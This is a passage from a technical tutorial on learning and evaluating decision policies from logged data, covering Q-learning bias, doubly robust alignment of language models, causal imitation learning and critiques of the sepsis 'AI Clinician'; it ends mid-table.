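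Wang and Tom also tried Q-learning and A-learning in their HIV simulation, where the true threshold at the second decision was a CD4 count of 360. They deliberately gave Q-learning a wrong outcome model.

| Method | What must be right | Average threshold | Standard deviation | Patients with the best treatment both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Outcome model | 319 | 13 | 92% |
| A-learning | Difference between actions, plus propensities or outcome without treatment | 359 | 9 | 98% |
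| Weighted search | Set of policies, plus propensities | 390 | 62 | Not reported |
| Doubly robust search | Set of policies, plus propensities or outcome model | 362 | 20 | 94% |

The comparison favors A-learning because its model of the difference between actions had the right form and its propensity model was correct. Q-learning's wrong threshold did less harm than it might seem, because patients near the true threshold lose little from the wrong treatment.

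Real data can be much thinner than this. Wu, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?*, applied Q-learning to a trial that started with 365 patients. After six weeks, 104 of them had been lost to follow-up, and only 78 non-responders were still being followed. Only non-responders who had started on placebo were randomized again. The learned policy suggested that patients with a manic or hypomanic episode just before their depression may do better without an added antidepressant. Wu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in a new trial, which is a sensible way to treat most learned policies.

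### When two actions are equally good

In the support example, escalating a problem that is already fixed makes no difference. In a real log, chance would make the estimated value of one action slightly higher, and Q-learning would keep the higher estimate. Picking the wrong action wouldn't hurt the customer, but the estimated value of the policy would be too high.

The larger of two estimates equals their average plus half the absolute difference between them. If the true values are equal, the average is right but the second part is always positive. With independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error s for each estimate, the average overstatement is

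s/√π ≈ 0.56s

For s = 0.03, the overstatement is about 0.017. If satisfaction scores in the support log are 0 or 1, the two estimates for problems fixed after a diagnosis have standard errors of 0.036 and 0.018, and the overstatement is 0.016. These tickets are 70% of all diagnosed tickets, so the learned policy's estimated value is 0.011 too high. That is more than half the best estimator's standard error of 0.019.

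More tickets don't solve this, because the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate. Statisticians call such a problem *non-regular*. The distribution of the estimate changes abruptly between a true difference of zero and any other difference, so no single normal approximation works for both. Exact ties may be rare, but we can't tell a true difference of 0.01 from a tie when we can only estimate it to within 0.04 from the log.

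When an ordinary confidence interval is built around the highest of several estimates, its misses tend to be too high. With two tied options and equal standard errors, an interval of 1.96 standard errors around the higher estimate still contains the true value 95% of the time, but nearly all of its misses are too high. With ten tied options, each with a standard error of 0.03, the highest estimate is too high by 0.046 on average, and the interval contains the true value only 78% of the time. A developer who scores ten prompts on one log and reports the best score has a similar problem, though a milder one if the ten estimates share some of their errors.

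A tie at the second decision also affects conclusions about the first. Laber, Lizotte and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic treatment regimes*, simulated nine two-stage problems with 150 patients each and correct models. They calculated 95% intervals for two coefficients in the first-stage model. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value across the nine problems.

| Interval | Effect of first treatment | Intercept |
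|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 92.5–93.9% | 89.2–94.0% |
| Bootstrap with shrinkage | 75.9–95.2% | 62.0–93.5% |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap | 94.5–96.6% | 94.2–95.2% |
| Adaptive interval | 94.3–97.1% | 94.0–95.2% |

Shrinkage pulls small estimated differences towards zero. At an exact tie, the recommended amount of shrinkage cuts the bias about 13-fold. When a small difference is real, however, shrinkage adds bias, which explains its poor results in some of these problems. Laber and colleagues propose an adaptive interval that uses worst-case bounds only for patients whose second-stage effect a test can't distinguish from zero. In the example where no treatment had any effect, this interval was about 15% wider than the ordinary bootstrap interval.

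### Getting an honest estimate

The ordinary bootstrap fails because it treats the estimated difference as the truth. If two tied actions happen to differ by 0.02 in the log, the differences in the resampled logs center on 0.02 rather than zero. The *m-out-of-n bootstrap* draws only m of the n tickets, which makes each resample noisier. When m is small enough, this noise is much larger than the accidental 0.02, and the resamples behave as they would under a tie. In theory, m must grow with n while m/n shrinks towards zero. *Inference for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao, 2013) develops a version for Q-learning that chooses m from the data.

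Cross-fitting creates another difficulty for the ordinary bootstrap. As *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding* points out, a resample can contain several copies of one case, and some copies may train the model that is applied to the others. The m-out-of-n bootstrap is valid under milder conditions here too.

A simpler method is sample splitting, in which the analyst learns the policy from half of the tickets and estimates its value on the other half, where the lucky errors that influenced the choice don't recur. For the support log, this raises the standard error from 0.019 to about 0.027. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates recovers much of the lost precision, but the result estimates the average value of two learned policies. In *Targeted Learning of an Optimal Dynamic Treatment*, van der Laan (2013) develops a cross-validated version for the doubly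 robust approach.

Splitting estimates the value of the learned policy, not of the best possible policy. A company needs the first value when it is about to deploy an agent, while the second is useful earlier, when it is deciding whether a personalized policy is worth building. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) estimates the second value by replacing the maximum with a smooth average that favors the better action. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes that some other methods assume there is only one best policy. This assumption fails in the support example.

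It is safest to hold out a separate log, preferably from a later month, and use it only once. If the developer uses it to choose among ten candidate policies, the selection bias returns.

### Conservative and implicit Q-learning

The same problem is more severe in offline reinforcement learning. A neural network can wrongly assign a high value to an action that never appears in the log. Taking the maximum over actions selects that error, and backward induction carries it to every earlier decision. Two widely used algorithms keep the learned policy close to the data.

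*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts the pessimism principle into the fitting of the Q-function. It adds a penalty that lowers the values of all actions, especially those with high predictions, and raises the values of logged actions. For a table with one decision, the result is

Q(a) = average outcome − α · (p(a)/π₀(a) − 1)

where π₀ is the logging policy's propensity and α sets the strength of the penalty. The probability p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)), so better-looking actions get more of it.

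In the log where staff escalated only 4 of 150 problems that persisted after a diagnosis, escalating scores 0.26 and not escalating scores 0.31 with α = 0.02, so the policy doesn't escalate. With the usual 80% escalation rate, the scores are 0.61 and 0.28, so it escalates. The penalty depends on the share of cases in which staff chose an action, not on the number of examples. A log 100 times as large would contain 400 escalations, enough to show that escalation helps, but the scores would stay the same unless the developer lowered α.

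*Implicit Q-learning*, which Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, never evaluates an action outside the log during training. It replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. At a setting of 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean, and near 1 it approaches the value of the best logged action. At 0.9, the value of a problem that persists after a diagnosis is 0.59 if staff escalated 80% of such problems, but 0.36 if they escalated 4 of 150. The algorithm then trains a policy to copy logged actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected.

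Neither algorithm corrects for hidden confounding, so if the log omits whether problems persist, both would learn from the misleading averages that made escalation look harmful. They also don't produce a confidence interval for the learned policy's value, so a developer still needs a separate log to evaluate it.

### Doubly robust alignment of language models

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the doubly robust estimator to training language models. Developers often train chat models on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two replies to a prompt. Here the prompt is the history, the reply is the action, and the model that wrote the replies is the logging policy, which this literature calls the *reference policy*. A preference model, which predicts which reply people will choose, replaces the outcome model.

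Common training methods each depend heavily on one of these parts. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, needs a reward model that scores replies, and errors in the scores carry over to the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model but depends on the reference policy's probabilities. Both usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each reply has a score and people's choices depend only on the difference between scores. This assumption rules out circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

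Xu and colleagues instead estimate how often a new policy's replies would beat the reference policy's. Let ĝ be the predicted probability that the first reply wins, Z be 1 if it did win and 0 otherwise, and w₁ and w₂ be the two logged replies' probabilities under the new policy divided by those under the reference policy. The estimate is the average of

ĝ(new reply, logged reply) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(Z − ĝ(first reply, second reply))

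with the first term averaged over new replies and both logged ones.

Suppose the reference policy writes long and short replies equally often, and people prefer long ones 70% of the time. A policy that always writes long replies should win 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60% of comparisons against the reference policy. A useless preference model that always predicts 0.5 gives a first term of 0.5. Half of the logged pairs contain one long and one short reply, and these pairs have an average correction of 0.2, so the corrections add 0.1 overall and bring the total to the correct 0.6. If the preference model is right, the corrections average zero and errors in the reference policy don't matter.

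The training method, DRPO, maximizes this estimate minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss from errors in the two models depends on the product of those errors. The corresponding bound for PPO depends directly on the reward error, and the one for DPO on the reference policy's error.

They first tested the estimator on generated movie reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model without fine-tuning, or both. When at least one was correct, the error became small as the data grew. When both were wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

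In a summarization task with a wrong reference policy, DRPO beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. In dialogue, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons against PPO and performed about as well as DPO. A more general preference model gave the best results on held-out prompts from the same dataset, but on an outside benchmark, DRPO only matched the DPO variants designed for noisy labels. AI judges decided all of these comparisons, so the win rates may partly reflect the judges' biases.

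The guarantees also require the probability ratios to stay below a fixed limit, but the ratios for whole replies can become enormous. Xu and colleagues cap them, which makes training more stable but weakens the correction. With a severe cap, the method relies mostly on its preference model, so a wrong preference model can still lead to wrong results even when the reference policy is exactly right.

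Double robustness doesn't help if the comparisons measure the wrong thing. People may prefer a confident support reply that fails to solve the problem, and both models could predict that preference perfectly. The method also treats each reply as a single decision. Applying it to a support conversation would require an outcome for the whole ticket and a way to account for how each reply changes what the customer says next.

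## Imitating people who know more than the model

The simplest way to train an agent on a log is to have it copy what people did. *Behavior cloning* trains a model to predict the logged action from the history, and the agent then takes the actions the model predicts. Cloning ignores outcomes, so it avoids the biased averages that made escalation look harmful. But hidden information causes a different problem, because the model learns how often staff took each action, averaged over situations that staff could tell apart and the model can't.

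Suppose again that the support log omits whether problems persist. Staff escalated 38% of diagnosed tickets overall, so an agent trained to imitate them escalates 38% of these tickets whether or not the problem persists.

| After a full diagnosis | Persisting problems escalated | Fixed problems escalated | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 80% | 20% | 0.792 |
| Cloned agent | 38% | 38% | 0.754 |
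| Always escalate | 100% | 100% | 0.81 |

The clone does worse than the staff it copied, although its predictions are as accurate as the log allows. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a general version of this for models trained to match an expert's action probabilities. Such a model can at best match the expert's average action probabilities given the model's inputs. The remaining loss is the mutual information I(A; R | Z), which measures how much the expert's extra information R reduces uncertainty about the action A once the model's information Z is known. For the escalation decision, this loss is about 0.24 bits per ticket, and neither a larger model nor a longer log would reduce it.

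### The prize and the frog

Hidden information can also lead a model to draw wrong conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows the prize's location, θ, always opens the right box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not θ.

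In this log, every opened box contains a prize. A model trained on it correctly learns that the expert's choice a reveals the location, so P(θ | a) = 1 when θ = a. It therefore predicts

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

with the sum over the two locations. This is right as long as the expert is choosing. If the model chooses, it picks a box at random because it has no information about θ. But it then applies the same formula to its own choice and predicts a prize with certainty, when the true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

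The error comes from Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert chooses. The model chose without seeing θ, so the correct factor is some probability q(a) that is the same for both locations. Writing do(a) for an action set in this way, q(a) cancels:

P(θ | do(a)) = q(a) · P(θ) / Σ q(a) · P(θ′) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

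The model should thus treat its own past actions as interventions and learn only from what happens after them.

The same error can occur on the support desk. Of the diagnosed tickets that staff escalated, 63% had a persisting problem. A cloned agent that escalates a ticket without seeing whether the problem persists would raise its estimate of that probability from 30% to 63% because of its own action. If it then told the specialist that the problem persists, it would be wrong 70% of the time.

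Over many steps, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing multiplies those odds by only 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so they double even after a loss. This model settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. With the correction, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

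Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to observational confounding. The two errors do occur at different points. Confounding biases an estimate made from the log, while self-delusion arises when a model that predicts the log perfectly starts to generate actions. However, Ortega and colleagues also call θ a confounder, and in the box example the same missing variable would cause both errors.

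Rich observations reduce the problem. If the customer writes "it's still broken" before the agent decides, the message already contains the hidden information, and treating the agent's own action as evidence adds almost nothing. The risk is greatest when the agent has to commit early. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model conditions on, and because people who state a name in writing usually know it, the model may build on the mistake.

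### When an imitator can match the expert

A learner can sometimes do as well as an expert despite missing some of the expert's information. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has cameras but no microphone. The views to the front, back and side are each 0 or 1 at random. The horn sounds when their sum is odd, and the driver always succeeds by acting exactly when it sounds. A learner with all three views can work out when the horn sounds and also succeed every time. Without the side camera, no policy succeeds more than half the time.

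*Causal imitation learning* uses a diagram of what influences what to determine whether the available variables are enough. The condition that Kumor and colleagues derive, called the *sequential π-backdoor criterion*, requires choosing a set of observed variables Zₖ for each action, all known before that action. The check works backwards from the last action and assumes that the imitator will also make the later decisions. Each action must meet one of two conditions:

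1. Given Zₖ, the expert's choice has no connection with the outcome except through the effect of the action itself.
2. The action has no effect on the outcome once the imitator's later actions are taken into account.

If every action passes, the imitator can match the expert by copying P(Aₖ | Zₖ). If no choice of sets passes, the log and the diagram cannot guarantee a match. The support log passes when it includes persistence. Otherwise, the escalation decision fails because no other recorded variable can substitute for persistence.

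The check has to include later decisions because a wrong early guess by the imitator can spoil a later action that it copies perfectly. In another of their examples, the expert's first action matches a coin toss hidden from the imitator. Both then see whether that coin matches a second hidden coin. The expert's rule for choosing the second action works only if the first action was correct, so the expert always succeeds, while the imitator, who has to guess the first coin, succeeds half the time.

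Matching an expert is also a different problem from estimating a policy's value. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), which covers single decisions, shows that behavior cloning is valid if the imitator can use everything that directly influenced the expert's action. This holds even when the log doesn't record the outcome, although the policy's value can't be estimated without it.

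### Long tasks and distorted sensors

Giving an imitator more variables can make it worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot in a maze with wind. The expert sees which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind distorts. In the demonstrations, the compass reading helps predict the expert's turns. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass steers the robot into walls.

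The criterion excludes the compass, but applying it to a thousand or more steps is impractical, so Tagor and colleagues apply it to a short window of recent steps and reuse the result throughout the task. They combine this with two existing methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL gives a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the learner's own, then uses a form of Q-learning. IQ-Learn looks for a Q-function under which the expert's behavior makes sense. The table shows how often each method reached the goal, including for a simulated humanoid whose vibration sensor is distorted by tremors.

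| Task | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The causal methods clearly do better in the first three rows. In the last row, the differences mean little because the imitators' standard errors are around two to three percentage points. The ordinary versions of SQIL, IQ-Learn and a third method scored about as well as the causal versions when the wind and tremors were the same as in the demonstrations. Testing a support agent on more tickets from the same period could miss the same kind of failure.

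These results will be hard to transfer to a support desk. Causal SQIL and IQ-Learn require interaction with the environment during training, so a company with only a log can use only causal cloning. All of the causal methods require a correct diagram. The short window also assumes that hidden influences fade within a few steps, but a customer's temper lasts longer than that.

### Using earlier history as an instrument

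Some hidden influences are unknown even to the expert. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline pricing as an example. Pricing experts know about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data. Changing operating costs also shift the final price, but the experts don't know about them. An imitator should infer the season as well as it can and ignore the cost shifts.

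If the cost shifts simply add to the experts' intended price, the average logged action given history hₜ is

E[aₜ | hₜ] = π(hₜ) + E[noise | hₜ]

where π(hₜ) is the experts' average intended action. The last term isn't zero, because the same noise also affected recent history. But if the noise lasts fewer than k steps, history from k steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. It can then serve as an instrument, and the imitator looks for the policy that satisfies

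E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

In the simulated pricing task, ordinary cloning performed close to a random policy even with the full history, while this method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. With k = 20, it did about as well as a method that ignores the season, because older history contains less information about current demand.

The developer has to know k or an upper limit on it. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests candidate instruments by checking whether the errors of the resulting policy are independent of the earlier state. With enough demonstrations, the test found a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in three simulated environments. It can't work in a linear system with normally distributed noise, because valid and invalid instruments both pass.

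Both methods recover only the average action given the history, not what the expert saw. The additive-noise assumption is also hard to apply to text. Noise can make a price five dollars too high, but there is no obvious way to subtract noise from a written reply. Shao and colleagues say their method doesn't suit some settings, especially healthcare, where hidden factors often act in more complicated ways.

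### Language models trained on transcripts

A support transcript may include an employee's reply, "your card expired on Tuesday," but not the account page where the employee read it. A model fine-tuned on many such replies could learn to state causes confidently without looking them up. The closest recent evidence comes from experiments in which a model imitates another copy of itself that has seen the answer.

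Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 correct answers to mathematics problems. In one version, the model that wrote the answers was given the solution, and in the other it wasn't.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers written without the solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
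| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

The answers written with the solution in view were much shorter and contained far fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to sound sure without learning how to find and correct its mistakes. Because length and hesitation changed together, this comparison can't separate their effects. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a similar experiment with relative losses of up to 17%, and attributes the harm to the kind of extra information rather than to self-distillation itself.

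The size of the information gap also matters. Hossain and colleagues cut off a small model's failed solutions partway and had the model continue them. It reached the right answer 37% of the time alone and 77% of the time with a reference solution. For solutions that had originally succeeded, the figures were 95% and 99%. Training only on the model's successful attempts, where the extra information mattered little, beat the standard method by 0.6 to 3.1 points across three model sizes.

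Extra information can still be useful in training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the informed and uninformed versions together and transfers skills from stronger agents whose reasoning is hidden. In *VC-OPD* (2026), which concerns questions about images, giving the teacher the answer raised the teacher's score above 90 but didn't produce the best student. Hints about what to look for in the image worked better, probably because the student could learn to find those things itself.

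None of these experiments measures how much damage training on human transcripts does. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites related evidence that fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can increase its false statements about things it had already learned.

### Closing the information gap

The simplest remedy for hidden confounding, recording what the expert saw, also works here if the agent gets the same information once deployed. With persistence in its input, the cloned support agent would match the staff's 0.792. Adding the field only to the training data would make the agent depend on information it lacks once deployed. A company can also restrict the expert to information the agent can obtain. *RAIL* (2026) does this with simulated teachers, and staff could similarly write demonstrations using only the information on the agent's screen.

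The agent could also ask the customer whether the problem persists. Cloning may not teach it to ask, because staff who can see the answer have no reason to. The company would need new demonstrations in which staff can't see the answer, or a training method that rewards useful questions.

Experts can also label the model's own runs. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden information says what they would have done, and training moves the model's prediction towards the expert's answer. The run then continues from the model's action, which teaches the model that its own choice is not evidence about the hidden situation. A log can't replace the expert, because when the model's action differs from the logged one, the log doesn't record what would have followed. What followed the same action on another ticket may not apply, because that ticket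 may have had a different hidden problem.

Such labels don't always help. In a toy example from *PAST* (2026), success means writing a string of identical bits. The teacher sees a bit that is hidden from the student and always writes it, so it always succeeds. The student writes random bits, which contain no information about the hidden one. The teacher's labels therefore average to 50/50 at every position, which is what the student already does. Copying the teacher's strings would work better here, because the student would learn to repeat its first bit.

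Douglas and colleagues reduced a small model's self-delusion without further help from experts. The model was first trained on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The settings of five switches changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The researchers then trained the model on its own games, with failures marked as failures, and its delusion score fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, so it mainly learned to recognize when it had failed. This method requires real feedback on the model's attempts. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own text without such feedback would only confirm its delusions.

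The last option is to train the agent to defer to a person or say that it doesn't know. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) suggests asking a model the same question in several ways and training it to say "I don't know" where its answers are unreliable. The scoring also has to favor deferring over unreliable guesses, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a deferral earns 0, guessing never scores worse than deferring. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points and deferring still earns 0, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. It should then defer in the box game, as long as it uses the correct probability of 1/2 and doesn't become certain by treating its own choice as evidence.

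## Testing an estimate before relying on it

An estimated policy value can look precise and still be badly wrong. The best-documented examples come from sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they vary widely in how much they give and when. Hospital databases record the doses and the deaths, so researchers have used them to look for a better treatment policy.

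### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned a treatment policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 recorded variables to sort patients at each step into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise. They estimated from the records how each action moves patients between states, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. They built 500 such models, each grouping patients into states differently, and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on expected reward.

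They then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Using self-normalized weighting, which this literature calls weighted importance sampling, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Patients whose doses happened to be close to the recommended ones also had the lowest mortality. Imperial College London's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, presented the system as a way to help doctors save lives, though the researchers called for prospective trials.

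The size of the gain was a reason for caution. On a scale from −100 to 100, a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 8% mortality, ignoring any discount for later outcomes, but 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. If the estimate were right, the policy would have halved deaths just by changing the doses of two existing treatments, when 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new ones had failed to reduce mortality.

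### Why giving no drugs scored well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in the original paper's results, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. This was a warning sign, because evaluating that policy by weighting keeps only patients who received neither treatment at any step, and most of them were never very sick. The weights can't correct for this, because intensive-care records contain almost no very sick patients who went untreated.

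Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that this explains the no-drug policy's score. They argued that it can't explain the score of the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. That answers only the simplest version of the objection, because weighting scores every policy on patients whose treatment happened to match it, and those patients can be unusual in other ways.

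Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the model recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied, fairly, that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. A stronger criticism is that the four-hour steps can hide the order of events. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after clinicians give a vasopressor. The record then shows normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the model may learn that the drug suits patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps are coarse.

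In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured how few patients such estimates depend on. They learned a policy similar to the AI Clinician's and tested it on 3,855 patients, of whom an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy of always giving the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients at every step.

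Gottesman and colleagues also examined the finding that patients who received the recommended doses died least often. Plotting mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended dose gives a U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap is zero. A random policy and a policy of no treatment produced similar curves. Sicker patients get larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the chart's scale, so patients with a large gap were mostly very sick.

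Some of the AI Clinician's developers also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which concludes that this kind of learning is most reliable for refining existing practice. That is a much more modest use than finding a policy that halves mortality.

### Ten policies, nine metrics and three rewards

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) checked whether the problem went beyond one system. They compared ten policies for treating sepsis: five naive rules, a network trained to imitate clinicians, and four reinforcement learning methods. Five of their nine metrics estimated policy value, and the other four measured similarity to the clinicians' treatments. They scored each policy on every metric with three rewards, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

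The reward used in the table subtracts points at each step according to how ill the patient is, and one more point if the patient dies. Zero would be a perfect score. The clinicians' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Self-normalized weighting | Same, with bootstrapping | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| "Weight" dosing rule | −3.78 | −4.73 | −0.30 |
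| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| Alternating rule | −4.58 | −5.43 | −0.54 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −5.41 | −1.54 |

In the first column, choosing treatments at random appears to beat intensive-care clinicians. A trivial dosing rule does best, although its agreement with the clinicians' choices rounds to zero. Three different policies all score exactly −4.58, probably because the same few patients carry nearly all the weight in each estimate.

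The doubly robust estimates rated all ten policies far above the clinicians, and giving every patient the maximum dose ranked second. A faulty outcome model is a much more likely explanation than all ten policies being far better than the clinicians.

The best algorithm also changed with the reward. The deep Q-network ranked first most often with the reward in the table, and conservative Q-learning did so with a reward based only on survival. With a third reward, based on organ failure and blood lactate, imitating the clinicians ranked first more often than any reinforcement learning method.

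Luo and colleagues attribute much of the problem to small propensities. An importance weight divides by the estimated propensity, so when the propensity is small, even a small error changes the weight a lot. If clinicians take an action 2% of the time and the model estimates 1%, the weight doubles, whereas an estimate of 49% for an action they take 50% of the time changes the weight by only 2%. Luo and colleagues report that the model of clinicians' behavior had its largest errors where its propensities were smallest.

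That evidence is weaker than it seems, because their measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the clinician took. This loss is large whenever p is small, even if p is exactly right. It would be better to take all the actions the model gave a probability of about 1% and count how often clinicians took them. Luo and colleagues tried recalibrating the probabilities, but this pushed more of them towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger. Some naive policies still beat the clinicians under all three rewards.

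### Sepsis studies since 2025

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors should add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The rule had a higher estimated value than actual practice, and the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when care matched it (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). They also compared actual practice with simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate exceeds a fixed level, and repeated the analysis with different rewards and time steps.

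These are clear improvements on the 2018 evaluation, but hidden confounding could still explain the result. The rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Kalimouttou and colleagues planned to report *E-values*, which measure how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and death to explain an effect away. If we treat 0.81 as a risk ratio, the E-value is about 1.8. An unrecorded sign of severity could plausibly be associated that strongly with both. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

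An average over all patients can also hide poor performance where advice matters most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another sepsis model on 6,928 patients. In a weighted estimate, its policy scored 2.97 points above the clinicians' (interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points below the clinicians', though the interval (−6.24 to 1.38) was too wide to show which was better. Relative to the clinicians, the policy still did significantly worse for these patients than for the rest.

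Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six complex written cases to 228 physicians, after five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Always following the model's single recommendation would have produced an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians without advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time, and those who saw the recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a nearby dose instead. The estimated value of following a model's advice is therefore a poor guide to what happens when doctors receive it. However, the ratings are expert opinions, and the decisions did not affect real patients.

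Evidence from real-time use is harder to find. *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), a registry entry from Imperial College London, describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in real time in intensive care with 64 participants. The entry, dated February 2023, lists the study's status as unknown. The study was observational, so its results would not settle whether the advice saves lives.

### Tests and the failures they detect

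Sepsis researchers learned most of these lessons after publishing. A developer can run the same checks before acting on an estimate.

| Test | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
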